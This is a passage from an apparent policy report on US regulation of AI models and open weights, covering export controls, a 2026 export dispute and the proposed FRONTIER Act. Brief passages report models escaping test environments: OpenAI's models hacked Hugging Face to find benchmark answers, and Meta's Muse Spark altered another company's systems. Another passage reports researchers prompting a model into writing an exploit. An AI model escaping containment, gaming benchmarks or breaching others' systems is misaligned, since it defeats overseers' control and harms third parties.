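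Mark and Scher examine a scheme that would let the government classify AI findings as secret, even those made by private researchers. The precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which certain nuclear information is secret from the moment anyone creates it. To stop a publication, the government would need a court order, and courts presume that such orders are unconstitutional. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court let newspapers publish a secret history of the Vietnam War. Under the test that Mark and Scher take from that case, a court can block publication only if it would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage.

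The best precedent for the government is *United States v. The Progressive* (1979), in which a federal judge stopped a magazine from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information, so no higher court ruled on it. The judge also had firm evidence of what hydrogen bombs do, whereas Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that nobody had demonstrated comparable destruction by AI. The government could now point to models that have found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities, but it would still have to connect the danger to a particular paper. A method that makes training 10% cheaper causes a disaster only if other people use it to build something dangerous, so the damage is hard to call direct or immediate.

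A treaty would not avoid this difficulty. In *Reid v. Covert* (1957), the Supreme Court refused to let an international agreement override constitutional rights.

Mark and Scher are more optimistic about requiring permission to train or release a model. If a court sees the rule as content-neutral, the government must show only that it is substantially related to an important interest. A rule that depends on the content of a model's output must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, which is much harder to prove. A compute threshold looks neutral, since it applies equally to a model trained on poetry and one trained on chemistry. A requirement that the model refuse to explain how to make a weapon is more likely to count as content-based.

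MIRI's draft lacks safeguards that *Freedman v. Maryland* requires when a licence restricts speech. It lets either the American or the Chinese inspector withhold approval, without setting a deadline for the decision or giving the developer a right of appeal. If a court treated an academic training run as part of protected research, Congress would have to add those safeguards, and a Chinese official's veto over an American university's training run would be especially hard to defend.

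Supporters of regulation can cite several cases in which courts upheld controls on software, such as a program for simulating nuclear reactions and designs for untraceable guns, because of what it did. They can also cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful conflict resolution, without requiring proof of an imminent attack. Mark and Scher compare such training with an open release that helps terrorists make biological weapons. The comparison is weaker for academic papers, because the Court distinguished working with a terrorist group from speaking independently, and a researcher who publishes for everyone is not working with anyone in particular.

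Critics of regulation argue that nobody can separate a language model's actions from its expression, since most of those actions begin as text. Mandatory safety training may also change a model's output on unrelated subjects. Mark and Scher reply that the purpose is to prevent dangerous conduct and that a better understanding of models should reduce the side effects. That understanding does not yet exist, so a court might reasonably want evidence about the side effects of a particular test.

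Mark and Scher liken model weights to object code, the machine-readable form of a program, because weights instruct a computer and people do not discuss them number by number. A university could answer that researchers who study the internal workings of models do examine weights and share them as scientific material. Mark and Scher concede that the academic setting helped Daniel Bernstein in the encryption case, but say that approval rules must cover universities as well as companies to screen every powerful model.

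An American agency would need clear authority from Congress, whatever the courts decided about speech. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required such authority for rules of major economic or political importance. Mark and Scher consider the Defense Production Act, which President Biden used for his 2023 order, too weak a basis for restricting open weights or classifying research. The prospects for new legislation are poor while President Trump is in office. Sriram Krishnan, an outgoing White House adviser, said that Trump would never support a formal licensing regime for AI, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #176 Part 2*.

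## Export licences and the 2026 dispute over open-weight models

President Trump opposes formal AI licensing but not export licences, which American law has long required for sensitive technology. In June 2026 the Commerce Department required export licences for two of Anthropic's models, and the company withdrew both models worldwide. Export law still restricts open weights less than most licensing proposals would, because it does not apply to technology that its owner has published.

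### Published technology, academic research and foreign students

Cremean (2026) defines export controls as federal rules that restrict the movement of goods, services, technology, information and money across borders. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the main set, the Export Administration Regulations. These regulations no longer cover a model's weights once the developer has posted them for anyone to download, so the developer needs no licence when someone in Beijing downloads them.

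The exclusion also covers material that authors hope to publish. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2018), they can send it to foreign co-authors, reviewers and conference organisers, and to others doing fundamental research. Encryption software is an exception because it can remain subject to the regulations even after publication. BIS could try to create a similar exception for model weights, but this would revive the constitutional dispute over Daniel Bernstein's encryption program.

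Fundamental research has its own exclusion, which covers work in science, engineering and mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share. BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* puts much academic research in this category. The regulation, BIS's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, requires that the researchers intend to publish and are free to do so. They may still delay publication briefly to protect a patent, and a sponsor may check that the results do not reveal its secrets.

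Universities need this exclusion because of the "deemed export" rule. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The rule exempts permanent residents of the United States but covers a Chinese doctoral student on a visa. If a lab's weights were controlled, giving that student access could require the same licence as sending them to China.

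For Larkfield, the imaginary university lab, the exclusions work out as follows:

| What Larkfield does | Do the export regulations apply to the weights? |
|---|---|
| Trains a model it intends to publish, with foreign students on the team | No, because this is fundamental research |
| Posts the weights for anyone to download | No, because they are published |
| Decides to keep the weights private | Yes, from the moment of that decision |
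| Lets a sponsor forbid publication | Yes, until the restriction ends |
| Studies a company's unpublished weights | Yes, because the research exclusion does not cover material that others release to researchers |

In the third row, the regulations penalise caution. They start to apply if Larkfield finds that its model is too dangerous to publish, and the lab may then have to check which of its own students can work with the model. Whether it needs a licence depends on the technology, the destination and the recipient, and BIS currently has no control category for model weights. But vague or broad controls can still deter people. Tech Policy Press' *AI Export Controls Need a Touchup, Not an Overhaul* warns that they could break up the international teams that American universities and research labs rely on.

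Weights are also hard to classify. The deemed-export rule does not cover object code, and Mark and Scher compare weights to object code in their First Amendment argument. If the comparison also held in export law, a university could share controlled weights with foreign students on campus without a licence. It would then strengthen the government's case for restricting publication but weaken its case for restricting access inside the country. Harvard Law Review takes the opposing view that giving someone access to weights is probably a release of technology, which the rule does cover.

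### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS briefly had a category for weights. On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, it issued the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule mainly concerned exports of advanced chips, but it also controlled the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*. Akin's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* confirms that the control did not cover weights freely available to the public.

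The threshold would have risen with the best open model. As ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* describes it, the rule left out any model trained with fewer operations than the most advanced published one. In effect,

threshold for a closed model = the larger of 10^26 and the training compute of the most advanced open model.

Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, trained with 3.8 × 10^25 operations, was too small to change which closed models needed an export licence. But if a company had published a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, this rule would have let developers export closed models trained with up to that many operations without a licence.

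A model built on someone else's open weights was controlled if the additional training used more than 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the compute used to train the most advanced open model, whichever was higher. If that open model were the same 2 × 10^26-operation model, the limit would be 5 × 10^25. A software firm that added 6 × 10^25 operations would need a licence to send the resulting model privately to customers in many countries, but not to publish its weights online.

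*The Open-Weight Paradox* criticises this exclusion for leaving most open-source development outside the controls. The rule's designers had a reasonable argument based on marginal risk, since refusing to let a company export a closed model achieves little if foreigners can download an equally good one. The floating threshold put that idea into law, but it measured compute instead of ability. An efficient open model could match a closed one without raising the threshold, and a large but mediocre open model could raise it enough to free much better closed models from control. The formula applied regardless of who had published the open model, so a Chinese release could have loosened American controls.

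The rule also applied to work done abroad. Under the text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), American controls covered a closed model above the threshold if it was trained in a foreign data centre that used controlled chips. They also covered fine-tuned or compressed versions of the model. Companies from listed allied countries could receive controlled weights without an individual licence if they stored them in a secure facility outside China and certain other countries. The rule included a warning that cloud providers should ask customers headquartered outside the allied group whether they planned to export such a model before helping to train it. A university renting out supercomputer time would have had to ask the same question.

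BIS gave exporters 120 days to comply with most of the rule. The Trump administration announced the rule's withdrawal on 13 May 2025, two days before that period ended, so the licensing of weights was never tested in practice.

### The June order and the controls on Anthropic

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional ability to find and exploit software flaws. President Trump responded by signing Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their abilities in cyber operations. Developers may then voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, whom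 the developer and the government choose together. A draft from May allowed 90 days, and some in the industry had pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

Larkfield's training compute is irrelevant because the trigger is a capability. The threshold is secret, so the lab could not look it up, but it could ask the government whether its model was covered. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* told universities that the order gave them no new regulatory obligations. The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of AI models.

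Anthropic released a new model in two versions on 9 June, Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for vetted cybersecurity partners. Three days later the Commerce Department told the company that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either version. The requirement covered foreign nationals inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, the company reported in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both versions off for everyone.

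Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS confidentially tell one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Harvard Law Review doubts that the law supported the letter, which cited a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China but covered all foreign nationals. Also, a person who prompts Fable receives an answer, not the weights. BIS has previously treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations, and has held that potential access to technology is not in itself a release. The government could reply that users might distil the model. According to a lawsuit filed on 23 June, access to a hosted model is not an export.

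That doubt concerns hosted models. Transferring unpublished weights fits the idea of an export much better, so export licences are better suited to controlling the weights, which a developer of open models intends to give away.

The controls ended on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the government had acted on a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable into identifying software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code to exploit one. The company says it trained a new filter that blocks this technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests. It also promised the government earlier access to its models, quick notice of serious misuse, and staff and computing for joint research.

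Anthropic reported that several other models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit. One of these models was Kimi K2.7, from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights. The marginal risk from the reported technique was therefore close to zero by NTIA's method, although Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. If Fable had been an open-weight model, neither the shutdown nor the new filter would have affected copies people had already downloaded.

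### Voluntary review or licensing in practice

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.6 publicly on 26 June. At the government's request, it began with a limited preview for a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given the company the "green light" for a broad launch. In early August the administration finished the voluntary framework called for in the June order, but decided not to publish it. According to a leaked detail reported in Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*, the framework leaves out open-weight models.

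Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that all this amounts to licensing. He says the administration now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. In his view, companies cannot treat a request as voluntary when a competitor has just lost its main product for almost three weeks. Secrecy makes abuse easier, because officials could favour a friendly company or demand changes to a model's political content without outsiders knowing.

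The administration describes its policy as cooperation. In the order, it promises not to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation", and the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the order as a way to strengthen cyber defence and keep the country's lead in AI. The disclaimer only limits what officials may do under one section of the order, and another section preserves agencies' existing powers, including export control. The letter to Anthropic was therefore compatible with the order's wording, even if it was hard to reconcile with its message.

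Anthropic's case was plainly licensing, since the company needed permission that Commerce could withhold. OpenAI's case is less clear, because no law required it to wait. But a developer that expects a letter like Anthropic's if it doesn't wait has much the same incentive as one that needs a permit. It also lacks the protections that usually come with a permit, such as published criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that any licensing system for weights should include First Amendment protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech.

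Conner does not oppose government power over releases in principle, and accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Conner proposes a law that would let the executive temporarily restrict a model, open or closed, subject to disclosure, judicial review and possibly a congressional override. Pending bills with emergency powers, such as the Frontier Act, are early attempts at such a law.

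A university such as Larkfield would gain little from the present arrangement. It would have to guess what officials expect, whereas a large company can keep staff in Washington to find out. Larkfield's best protection is the reported exclusion of open weights, but it cannot read the text of that exclusion, and the administration could change it without notice.

### What controls can reach after publication

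Commerce acted three days after Fable's release. For an open model, three days is a long time. The weights of Kimi K3, which Moonshot published in July, take up about 1.56 terabytes. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, a full copy takes

(1.56 × 10^12 bytes × 8 bits) ÷ 10^9 bits per second ≈ 12,500 seconds,

or about three and a half hours. One such connection could download the model 20 times in three days, and every recipient could pass it on.

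A licence can therefore delay the first release if the government acts before the upload. It is uncertain whether a court would uphold a letter sent to a company just before publication. A university would have a further defence, because the regulations do not cover fundamental research that it intends to publish, even before publication. The delay would also apply only to developers within reach of US law. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, points out that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, including Kimi K3, GLM 5.3 and Qwen3.8.

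According to Hedlin, the UK government's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that leading open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. If that gap applied to Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April, comparable open models would arrive between August and November. The order's 30 days of government access would take up between a seventh and a quarter of the gap. That could give defenders time to repair the most important software, but it would not keep these abilities from the public for long. The estimate covers only cyber operations, so it doesn't show how soon open models will catch up in other areas, such as biology.

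In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) accepts that developers lose control once they publish their weights, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. One possible chokepoint is chips, because a developer needs many of them to train the next model. Another is cloud providers, which the Diffusion Rule used. In *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) adds the sites that host model files, such as Hugging Face, and the American cloud companies that people use to run them.

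How well these measures would work depends on the size of the model. Kimi K3 is a 1.56-terabyte file that few people can run at home, so most users need a data centre, and a ban that covered cloud companies would be a serious obstacle. Other open models fit on a personal device, where no intermediary is involved after the download. MacCarthy compares a ban with gun control, which reduces harm even though some criminals still get guns. Driving a dangerous model onto hidden websites would deter ordinary companies and casual offenders, but it would do less against a foreign intelligence service or a skilled criminal group, which may be the users who matter most for a model that is good at hacking.

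An essay in Just Security objects to export controls on open models because checking downloaders' identities would end open access in the usual sense, and because the controls do little about misuse inside the United States. A controlled-access scheme for researchers might work, but a lab that adopted it would lose the exclusion for published technology, because the weights would no longer be available to everyone.

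### The July dispute over Chinese models

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and independent evaluators placed it near Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on several benchmarks. Six days later Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Fable on an industrial scale, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions*. Kratsios also alleged that the company had used export-restricted Nvidia chips in Thailand. Moonshot had already denied distillation. Several researchers doubted there had been enough time for it, because Fable had been publicly available for three days in June and about two weeks in July before K3's release.

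Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on the same day that sanctions and Entity List designations were possible. The Entity List mainly restricts what others may send to a listed company, such as American chips, so a listing would not stop an American university from downloading K3. Sanctions could forbid dealings with Moonshot, which would most clearly affect businesses that need a contract with it. K3's terms require a separate agreement from companies with high revenue from reselling access to the model. It is less clear whether using a free file already on one's own computer counts as a dealing. According to Lawfare, officials also discussed making companies liable for hosting Chinese models, which would have directly affected American cloud providers.

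Nearly 200 start-ups wrote to Trump on 22 July to oppose a ban on Chinese open models, which they said would raise their costs and entrench a few American suppliers. Two days later Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared a letter titled "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". It asked Washington to avoid "premature restrictions on open models", expand researchers' access to computing, and address unlawful distillation with specific legal measures. The first 25 signatories included Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Mozilla, and OpenAI and Google soon joined. Anthropic and Amazon had not signed when the list reached 77 in late July. By September it had more than 230 signatories.

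Many signatories had a financial interest in open models, including Nvidia, which sells the hardware people run them on, and Meta, which publishes them. But a recent incident gave some support to the letter's claim that open models help defenders. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems in search of benchmark answers. Hugging Face said it used an open Chinese model to help contain the attack because leading American closed models refused to process the forensic data. This is only one incident, and a closed provider could fix the problem by giving verified defenders a less restricted version, as Anthropic does with Mythos.

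Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights, and he called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He agreed that open models widen access and competition, but disputed that openness reliably helps defenders more than attackers. He proposed tighter controls on chip exports, action against industrial-scale distillation, and safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

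The last proposal does not settle the hardest case, an open-weight model that fails the test. If failure only produced a warning, the developer could publish anyway. If failure blocked the release, as Anthropic's support for a government power to stop unsafe deployments suggests it would, the law would ban some open models but still allow open release in general. The developer of a closed model that failed could add a filter and apply again, but an open developer would have to change the model itself.

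Academics faced a threat from both governments. Catherine Thorbecke wrote in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that losing Chinese models could be even more devastating for the foreign start-ups and research institutions that use them than for China's own industry. She was writing about Beijing's October export proposal, but an American ban on hosting Chinese models would have had a similar effect on a university that runs them on rented machines.

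### Whether government review should cover open models

MacCarthy thinks the industry's campaign succeeded too well. Banning open models would be a terrible idea, MacCarthy argues, but they should undergo the same review as closed models. The strongest evidence for this comes from two accidents. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model, got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Kimi K3 also escaped from its test environment but didn't break into anyone else's systems. In August Meta was planning to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no sense in testing that model less thoroughly because its weights would be public.

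Testing the original version of an open model is useful because most users never remove its safeguards. A hospital that downloads a model and runs it unchanged benefits if someone has checked that it doesn't attack other computers without being instructed to. The usual objection is that users can strip the safeguards in minutes, so testing the original proves little. MacCarthy answers that people can also defeat the safeguards of closed models through fine-tuning or distillation, but this understates the difference, because only a closed provider can watch for such attempts. To assess deliberate misuse, reviewers would have to remove the safeguards themselves and test the resulting version, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

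MacCarthy would require both foreign and domestic models to pass the review before entering the American market, and would ban those that fail. The United States could then offer access to that market in its safety talks with China. This might influence a company such as Moonshot, which sells services as well as publishing weights. A foreign university that posts a model and sells nothing has less to lose, although American hosting sites and cloud companies could refuse to host its model.

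The design of the review would matter more to Larkfield than the principle. The June order's capability test would apply to the lab only if its model was unusually good at hacking, so it would suit Larkfield better than a compute threshold that covers large but harmless models. But to give the government 30 days of access, a lab would need to keep its model secure in the meantime and spare engineers to answer officials' questions. The export regulations already address part of the problem, because research that a lab voluntarily submits to government review still counts as intended for publication if the lab releases it in line with the outcome. Larkfield could therefore take part without losing its exclusion, but only if it accepted any controls that resulted from the review.

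## The FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act

While the administration reviewed models in private, members of Congress began drafting their own federal oversight. By 4 June 2026, two days after President Trump's order, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* shows that the first part of the draft used most of the terms in the later FRONTIER Act. Obernolte introduced that bill, H.R. 9925, on 23 July, with Trahan among five original cosponsors. The SAFE AI Act, a stricter proposal from three other representatives, followed as an outline in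 November and as draft text in December. None of the three proposals is law.

### Licences for the verifiers

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would license the organisations that check developers, rather than the developers themselves. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would license these "independent verification organizations". An applicant would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan of its tests and methods. Only the very largest developers would have to hire one of these organisations.

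The verifier assesses whether the developer's safety framework, management and monitoring achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as mitigation good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The verifier reports at least every six months. The developer then has 14 days to explain how it will address any recommended corrections, and the verifier has seven more days to judge whether the response is adequate. Neither the verifier nor the Under Secretary can refuse permission for a release. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who can issue an emergency order.

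Weighing benefits should help developers of open models. A verifier could count the value of open weights to researchers, or to a hospital that keeps its data in-house, which a test based only on danger would exclude. But a verifier can lose its licence if models it approved turn out to fall short, unless it had identified the problem and the developer ignored its advice. Since nobody can correct every copy of a published model, a verifier has a professional reason to be more cautious about open releases.

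A verifier may subcontract parts of an assessment to specialists, including those at universities. A biology department, for example, could judge whether a model's advice on pathogens would work. Subcontractors have to meet the same conflict-of-interest rules as verifiers, which could exclude academic groups that depend on money from AI companies.

### Three tiers of developer

The bill combines a training compute test with revenue and spending tests, which count affiliates and cover the previous 36 months.

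| Tier | Trigger | Duties it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | A transparency report by the time of deployment; no knowingly false statements in it; incident reports within 72 hours, or 24 hours to the police if someone is in imminent danger |
| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | A published safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements; a yearly independent audit; registration and a fee; quarterly summaries of risks from internal use |
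| Very large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

Representative Scott Franklin, a cosponsor, described the bill as "focusing only on the handful of companies" at the frontier, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). That is accurate for the upper tiers, but the lowest tier has no revenue or spending floor. The bill applies to any "entity" in interstate or foreign commerce and has no clause on universities, nonprofits or open-source developers. The New York and Illinois laws list who counts as a person, and those lists seem to leave out state universities. This bill has no such list, so a public university would probably be covered.

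Larkfield, the imaginary university lab, has no duties for its current model. A successor with ten times the compute, 1.2 × 10^26 operations, would put it in the lowest tier. The lab takes in $40 million a year, or $120 million over 36 months, which meets the revenue test for a large developer. But it would stay in the lowest tier because even if it spent its whole budget on AI, it would reach only 12% of the $1 billion spending threshold. Free time on a public supercomputer probably wouldn't count as spending, since the bill counts amounts a developer has "paid or incurred". SB 1047, California's vetoed bill, would have counted that time at its market value.

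The spending test also protects rich universities. They can count as large developers under the state laws because of their revenue, but they would count under the FRONTIER Act only if they also spent an average of $333 million a year on AI.

However, requiring both revenue and spending would keep well-funded start-ups with little revenue out of the higher tiers. The start-up in the earlier example, which Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test would cover from the outset, would stay in the lowest tier until its revenue over three years exceeded $50 million. A company that gives its models away could stay there for a long time. It could publish one of the world's most capable models with a transparency report but no safety framework or audit.

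The lowest tier combines light duties with heavy penalties. Any frontier developer that breaks the reporting rules can owe up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. If Larkfield published its transparency report 40 days late, the maximum penalty would be $40 million, its entire annual budget. A court could impose far less, but the bill has no lower ceiling for nonprofits. The three state laws reserve their main penalties for large developers, so the federal bill is harsher on a small lab in this respect.

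### The clauses that bear on open weights

The bill never uses the term "open-weight", but several of its definitions determine how it would treat an open release. It defines deployment in the same words as the state laws, so making a model available for copying and modification counts as deployment. The definition excludes access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model. Larkfield could therefore send its weights to ten security firms for testing and would not have to file a report until it published them. As in California and New York, access for purely theoretical research might not fall under this exclusion.

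The transparency report must include the same basic facts that the state laws require, along with any assessments of catastrophic risk that the developer carried out under its safety framework. A developer in the lowest tier does not need a framework, so Larkfield could apparently leave that part empty. The bill lets a developer publish the report and the weights at the same time, so the government may learn about an open release no earlier than the public does.

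A developer would have to assess catastrophic risk when it makes a "substantial modification", defined as a significant change in how it deploys a model, such as adding a feature, allowing fine-tuning or "releasing a model weight". A company that has offered a model through an API for six months would therefore need a new report before publishing the weights. This is sensible, because its first assessment may have relied on filters and monitoring that downloaded copies do not have. If the developer is very large, releasing the weights would also let the Under Secretary order an extra assessment.

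But the definition is partly circular, because a release counts as a substantial modification only if it makes a risk assessment necessary. A developer confident in its model could argue that no assessment is needed. The Under Secretary would have 180 days after enactment to write criteria that settle such cases. The Under Secretary would also write the minimum requirements for safety frameworks, which could require large developers to test deliberately modified versions of their models before publishing weights. The state laws let developers decide whether to run such tests.

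Security duties are easier for an open developer to meet because, as in the state laws, they cover only "nonpublic model weights".

The reporting rules fit less well. Under the FRONTIER Act, any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or modification of them, is a critical safety incident. The state laws count such an event only if it leads to death or injury. If Larkfield's terms forbid military use and the lab learns that someone has fine-tuned a copy for a weapons maker, it may have to report this within 72 hours even if nothing has gone wrong. It could avoid the question by publishing under the MIT licence, which authorises almost any change. The bill thus gives developers a small incentive to drop use restrictions that might discourage misuse. "Loss of control" of a model is also reportable, but the bill does not define it. The term presumably refers to a model that acts against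 its developer's wishes, but publishing weights is also a loss of control in the ordinary sense.

The bill also leaves unclear whether a developer can assess marginal risk by comparing its release with existing open models. For weapons, the bill counts a model's help as a catastrophic risk only if the assistance "is not publicly available". An open developer could argue that help available from another open model is already public. But a separate exclusion, for information people can find elsewhere, rules out foundation models as a source, as the state laws do, so the developer could make this comparison only if the first clause governs. That reading gives effect to the bill's words about assistance, but lawmakers could remove the doubt by stating which comparison they intend.

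### Thresholds that can only rise

The Under Secretary must review the compute, revenue and spending thresholds at least every two years, but can only raise them. A higher compute threshold would exempt ordinary models as cheaper computing lets more organisations afford large training runs. This would address the complaint that a threshold of 10^26 operations will soon cover many harmless models.

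Better algorithms require a change in the other direction. If the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, then after two years a developer could match today's 10^26-operation model with

10^26 ÷ 3^2 ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 operations.

That is slightly less than Larkfield used for its current model. A lab of its size could then publish a model as capable as those the bill now covers without having to produce even a transparency report. If such models were dangerous, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them. The Center for AI Policy's draft had the opposite bias, since its yearly review was only meant to identify inadequate thresholds. The FRONTIER Act's version benefits universities, but it makes the law weakest some way behind the frontier, where open models are likely to spread dangerous abilities.

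### An emergency order against a published model

The bill's strongest power applies to every tier. The Secretary of Commerce may suspend or restrict a frontier developer's development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a present or impending risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with weapons, committing certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

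Suppose Larkfield publishes its successor model, and a week later researchers find that a copy without safeguards can attack power stations on its own. The Secretary could serve a provisional order at once, explaining in writing why there was no time for the usual notice. The order would last up to 45 days. If Larkfield asked for a hearing the next day, the Secretary would have 30 days to decide, and the order would lapse a week after the decision unless a final order replaced it. A final order would last 90 days and need a written finding, as would each renewal.

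The order applies to the named model and, unless it provides otherwise, to any version made by modifying the weights. It also covers models that someone later trains largely on the original's outputs. But the list of people it binds is much shorter than the list of people who might have such a model:

| Who has the model | Does the order bind them? |
|---|---|
| Larkfield | Yes |
| The site that hosts Larkfield's own download page | Probably, once it knows of the order, because it takes part in the lab's release |
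| Someone who independently posts a copy elsewhere | No |
| A bank that runs a fine-tuned copy | No, even though the order covers modified versions |
| A criminal group with the original file | No |

The order binds the developer, its affiliates, successors and assigns, and anyone who knows of the order and acts "in concert or participation" with them. That wording resembles the rule for court injunctions, which do not normally bind people who act independently. An "assign" is someone who takes over a party's rights. A person who downloads a file under an open licence ordinarily gets only permission to use it, and so is not an assign. The clause on modified versions therefore prevents Larkfield from releasing a compressed copy under a new name, but it gives the Secretary no power over the bank.

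The definition of an affiliate also has a gap, because it mentions only control "through an intermediary". Read literally, it would exclude a university that controlled Larkfield directly. This is probably a drafting error, and the university would still have to avoid helping the lab break the order.

The Secretary might be able to reach some other holders with separate orders. The bill authorises an order against "a frontier developer" about "a frontier model", and does not require the developer to have trained that model. The Secretary could apparently order a large cloud company that had trained its own frontier model to stop hosting Larkfield's, but could not order a small hosting company that had never trained one to do so. The bank could receive an order too if its fine-tuning made it a frontier developer, a question the state laws also leave open.

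The bill does not require people to delete copies they already have, and it does not allow the Secretary to seize them. Larkfield should be able to comply by taking down its download and stopping its own use of the model, because the order concerns the developer's conduct. Breaking an order can cost $10 million per violation per day, a quarter of the lab's budget, and a person who breaks one wilfully can go to prison for up to ten years.

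Other copies would also help Larkfield challenge the order, because the Secretary must lift it if the suspended activity would no longer present an imminent catastrophic risk. Larkfield could argue that its download page adds almost no risk once thousands of people have the file. The Secretary could reply that taking the official page down still slows casual users and warns companies to stop. But the order becomes harder to defend the more widely the model has spread.

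An order before publication would be far more effective, because it could keep the file from leaving the lab, but the Secretary would need advance warning to issue one. A very large developer has a verifier inside its operations, and a large one reports regularly on internal use. Larkfield has no verifier and doesn't file these reports, so the government would probably learn of a dangerous model there only if the lab chose to disclose it. The power therefore works best on big companies that host their models and worst on small developers that publish theirs.

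Foreign developers are a partial exception to this weakness. The Secretary could serve an order on China's Moonshot AI, for example, because the bill covers foreign commerce. Even if Moonshot ignored the order, an American hosting company working with Moonshot would have to comply once it knew of the order, though an American who had already downloaded the model would not.

The bill also makes this procedure the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a frontier developer's model because of imminent catastrophic risk. If such a risk was the reason for the June export letter to Anthropic, a similar letter would be unenforceable under the bill. The rule protects only developers, so officials could still use other laws against independent hosts and users who download their models. They could also restrict a developer on other grounds.

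The hearing gives developers some of the protection that licensing proposals often lack. The Secretary must share the evidence behind the order and show that the evidence is adequate, whereas the Center for AI Policy's draft required applicants to prove that their models were safe. But courts cannot review a provisional order until a final one replaces it, except for claims that the emergency section or the Secretary's authority is unconstitutional. A university that accepted the law but thought one order violated its freedom to publish might have to wait 45 days to challenge it in court. If judges treat publishing weights as speech, this delay would be hard to reconcile with the prompt review that *Freedman v. Maryland* requires.

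### What happens to state law

The July text would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers related to transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as the targets. Unlike the three-year pause in the Great American AI Act, this limit would have no end date.

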